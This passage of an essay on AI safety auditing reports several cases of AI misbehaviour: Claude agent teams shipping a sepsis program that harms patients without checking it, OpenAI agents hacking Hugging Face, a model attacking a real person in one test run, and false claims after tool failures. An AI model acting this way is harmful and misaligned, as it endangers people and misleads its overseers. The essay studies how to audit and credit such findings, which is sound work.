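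Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no wasted treatments, that would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. The pattern was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or on only one task, therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will do on a different task.

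The researchers looked for the reason in the transcripts. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had noticed. Each programmer had finished their own part, and nobody was responsible for checking that the whole program was safe. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4.

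They then tried various ways of organising the team. The table gives some average results for the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 points |
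| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | 32 points |

The safety lead could change any file, no matter who wrote it. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having the agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

These results are good evidence about what helps, because the researchers chose the arrangement for each run and repeated most arrangements about 30 times per model. The evidence about the cause is weaker. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts, and in the news task those behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. The researchers also tested only Claude models as agents.

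The experiment involved writing software, but an automated audit can be divided in the same way, with one agent finding failures, another removing duplicates and a third writing the report. Each agent might do its part well without any of them checking whether the finding as a whole is true.

### Asking authors to explain their results

Mathematicians and computer scientists have begun to confront the question of credit, because AI can now prove important results that the person submitting them may not understand. A computer-checked proof is like a test case that reliably reproduces a bug. Anyone can confirm that it works, but that doesn't show that its author knows why it works.

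STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

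The rule rewards explanation without trying to find out who or what had the idea. That seems wise, given how badly the Linux kernel's attempt to label AI help went. But a video is a weak test, because an author can read out an explanation that a model wrote, and the viewer can't interrupt with a question. Submissions have still risen under the rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings, though there might have been even more without the limit.

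A group of theory professors has made a similar proposal for hiring, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The cap leaves candidates little reason to produce a fourth paper instead of working to understand the first three. An interview is also harder to fake than a video, because a committee can ask what would change if one assumption failed. Both reforms are too new for anyone to know whether they work.

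### A discovery with no known function

A dispute in biology shows what can happen without such rules. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude does not train on users' conversations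 and that its biology team cannot read them.

If Mestre is right, the Copenhagen team found the system first and Anthropic announced it first. Neither had explained it publicly. Independent discovery is common in science, so the overlap alone doesn't show that anything improper happened. A full record of people's instructions to the agents would help settle how much of the search Claude directed, but not who deserves credit for the discovery, because the hardest part, working out what the system does, remained to be done.

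### What could safety researchers change?

Some lessons from software bugs carry over to safety research better than others.

| Proposal | Evidence for it | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Name separately who found, explained and fixed a failure | CVE entries show that a catalogue can do this | That it would change what researchers choose to do |
| Count causes as well as transcripts | Crash counts overstated the number of bugs enormously | That causes in training are as distinct as bugs |
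| Set a budget for checking before a search starts | Curl, Microsoft and Anthropic's scans all ran into backlogs | That audit teams will have the same problem |
| Make one person or agent responsible for the whole finding | It worked for teams writing software | That it works for audits |
| Report how many runs failed, and out of how many | Behaviour varied between runs in the AISI incident | Nothing |
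| Plant known failures to test the audit | Gupta and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues have done it | That real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones |

Separate credit could begin with the authorship notes that many journals already print. A report on the bookkeeping assistant might name the person who ran the audit, the person who showed that failed tool calls trigger the false claims, and the team that retrained the model. It should also name the auditor and the judge, because other researchers need that information to repeat the work. A funder could then pay for a good explanation of someone else's finding, whereas a prize for the first discovery rewards only the finder.

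Counting by cause requires someone to decide which transcripts share a cause. AI judges could probably do a first pass. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) asked three models whether 247 pairs of descriptions of faults in an AI test referred to the same root cause. Any two models agreed on 79–88% of the pairs. A person also checked every exact match behind the study's main result and found none wrong. But faults in a written test are easier to identify than the causes of a model's behaviour. Until someone has found the cause, it would be more honest to count triggers, such as "false claims after a tool fails", and to label them as triggers.

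A checking budget can be a simple calculation. Suppose a team has 40 hours for checking, each flagged transcript takes an hour to check, and the judge flags one in 20. The team can then check all the flagged transcripts from a run of 800 (40 × 20). If it runs 8,000, the judge will flag about 400 and the team will leave about 360 of them unchecked, but it may still be tempted to announce all 400 as findings.

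Large investigations need a budget for computing as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on analysing them with AI, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the money went on other files. The investigators still had doubts about whether their AI tools' reports were truthful.

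### When should a raw finding come first?

A serious argument against asking for more explanation is that a raw finding can be an early warning, and a rule that delays reporting it until someone understands it could do real damage.

AISI published its first report on the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026 and its investigation of the model's behaviour on 23 October. If it had waited for the investigation, other organisations testing the model would have gone eleven more weeks without the warning. AISI also stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. It didn't need to know the cause to do this, because the change would protect people whatever the model's reasons had been.

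Outsiders also often cannot explain the behaviour they report. Anyone can read the picture library's code and find the multiplication, but normally only the developer of a commercial model can inspect its training. A programme that rewarded only root causes would mostly reward the company's own staff, much as a bounty for patches would mostly reward maintainers. It is fair to ask outsiders for the exact set-up, the number of runs, the number of failures and, if possible, what triggers the behaviour.

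In AI safety research, the work of checking reports also falls on different people. A company that sells access to a model has far more money than curl's maintainers, chose to release the model, and is the only one that can retrain it. It therefore has less excuse for rejecting a true report just because the sender couldn't explain it. Independent evaluators and academic groups are closer to curl's position, and many unexplained transcripts could overwhelm them just as easily.

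How long researchers should wait before reporting a finding therefore depends on what could happen in the meantime. If a model has attacked a real person once in 43 runs, the developer should hear about it the same day, even if nobody can reproduce the attack. If a judge has given a model 7 out of 10 for flattery, someone can spend a week reading the transcripts first with little loss. The value of early warning justifies sending the first report quickly and thanking whoever sent it, but not crediting that person with an explanation that somebody else still has to find.
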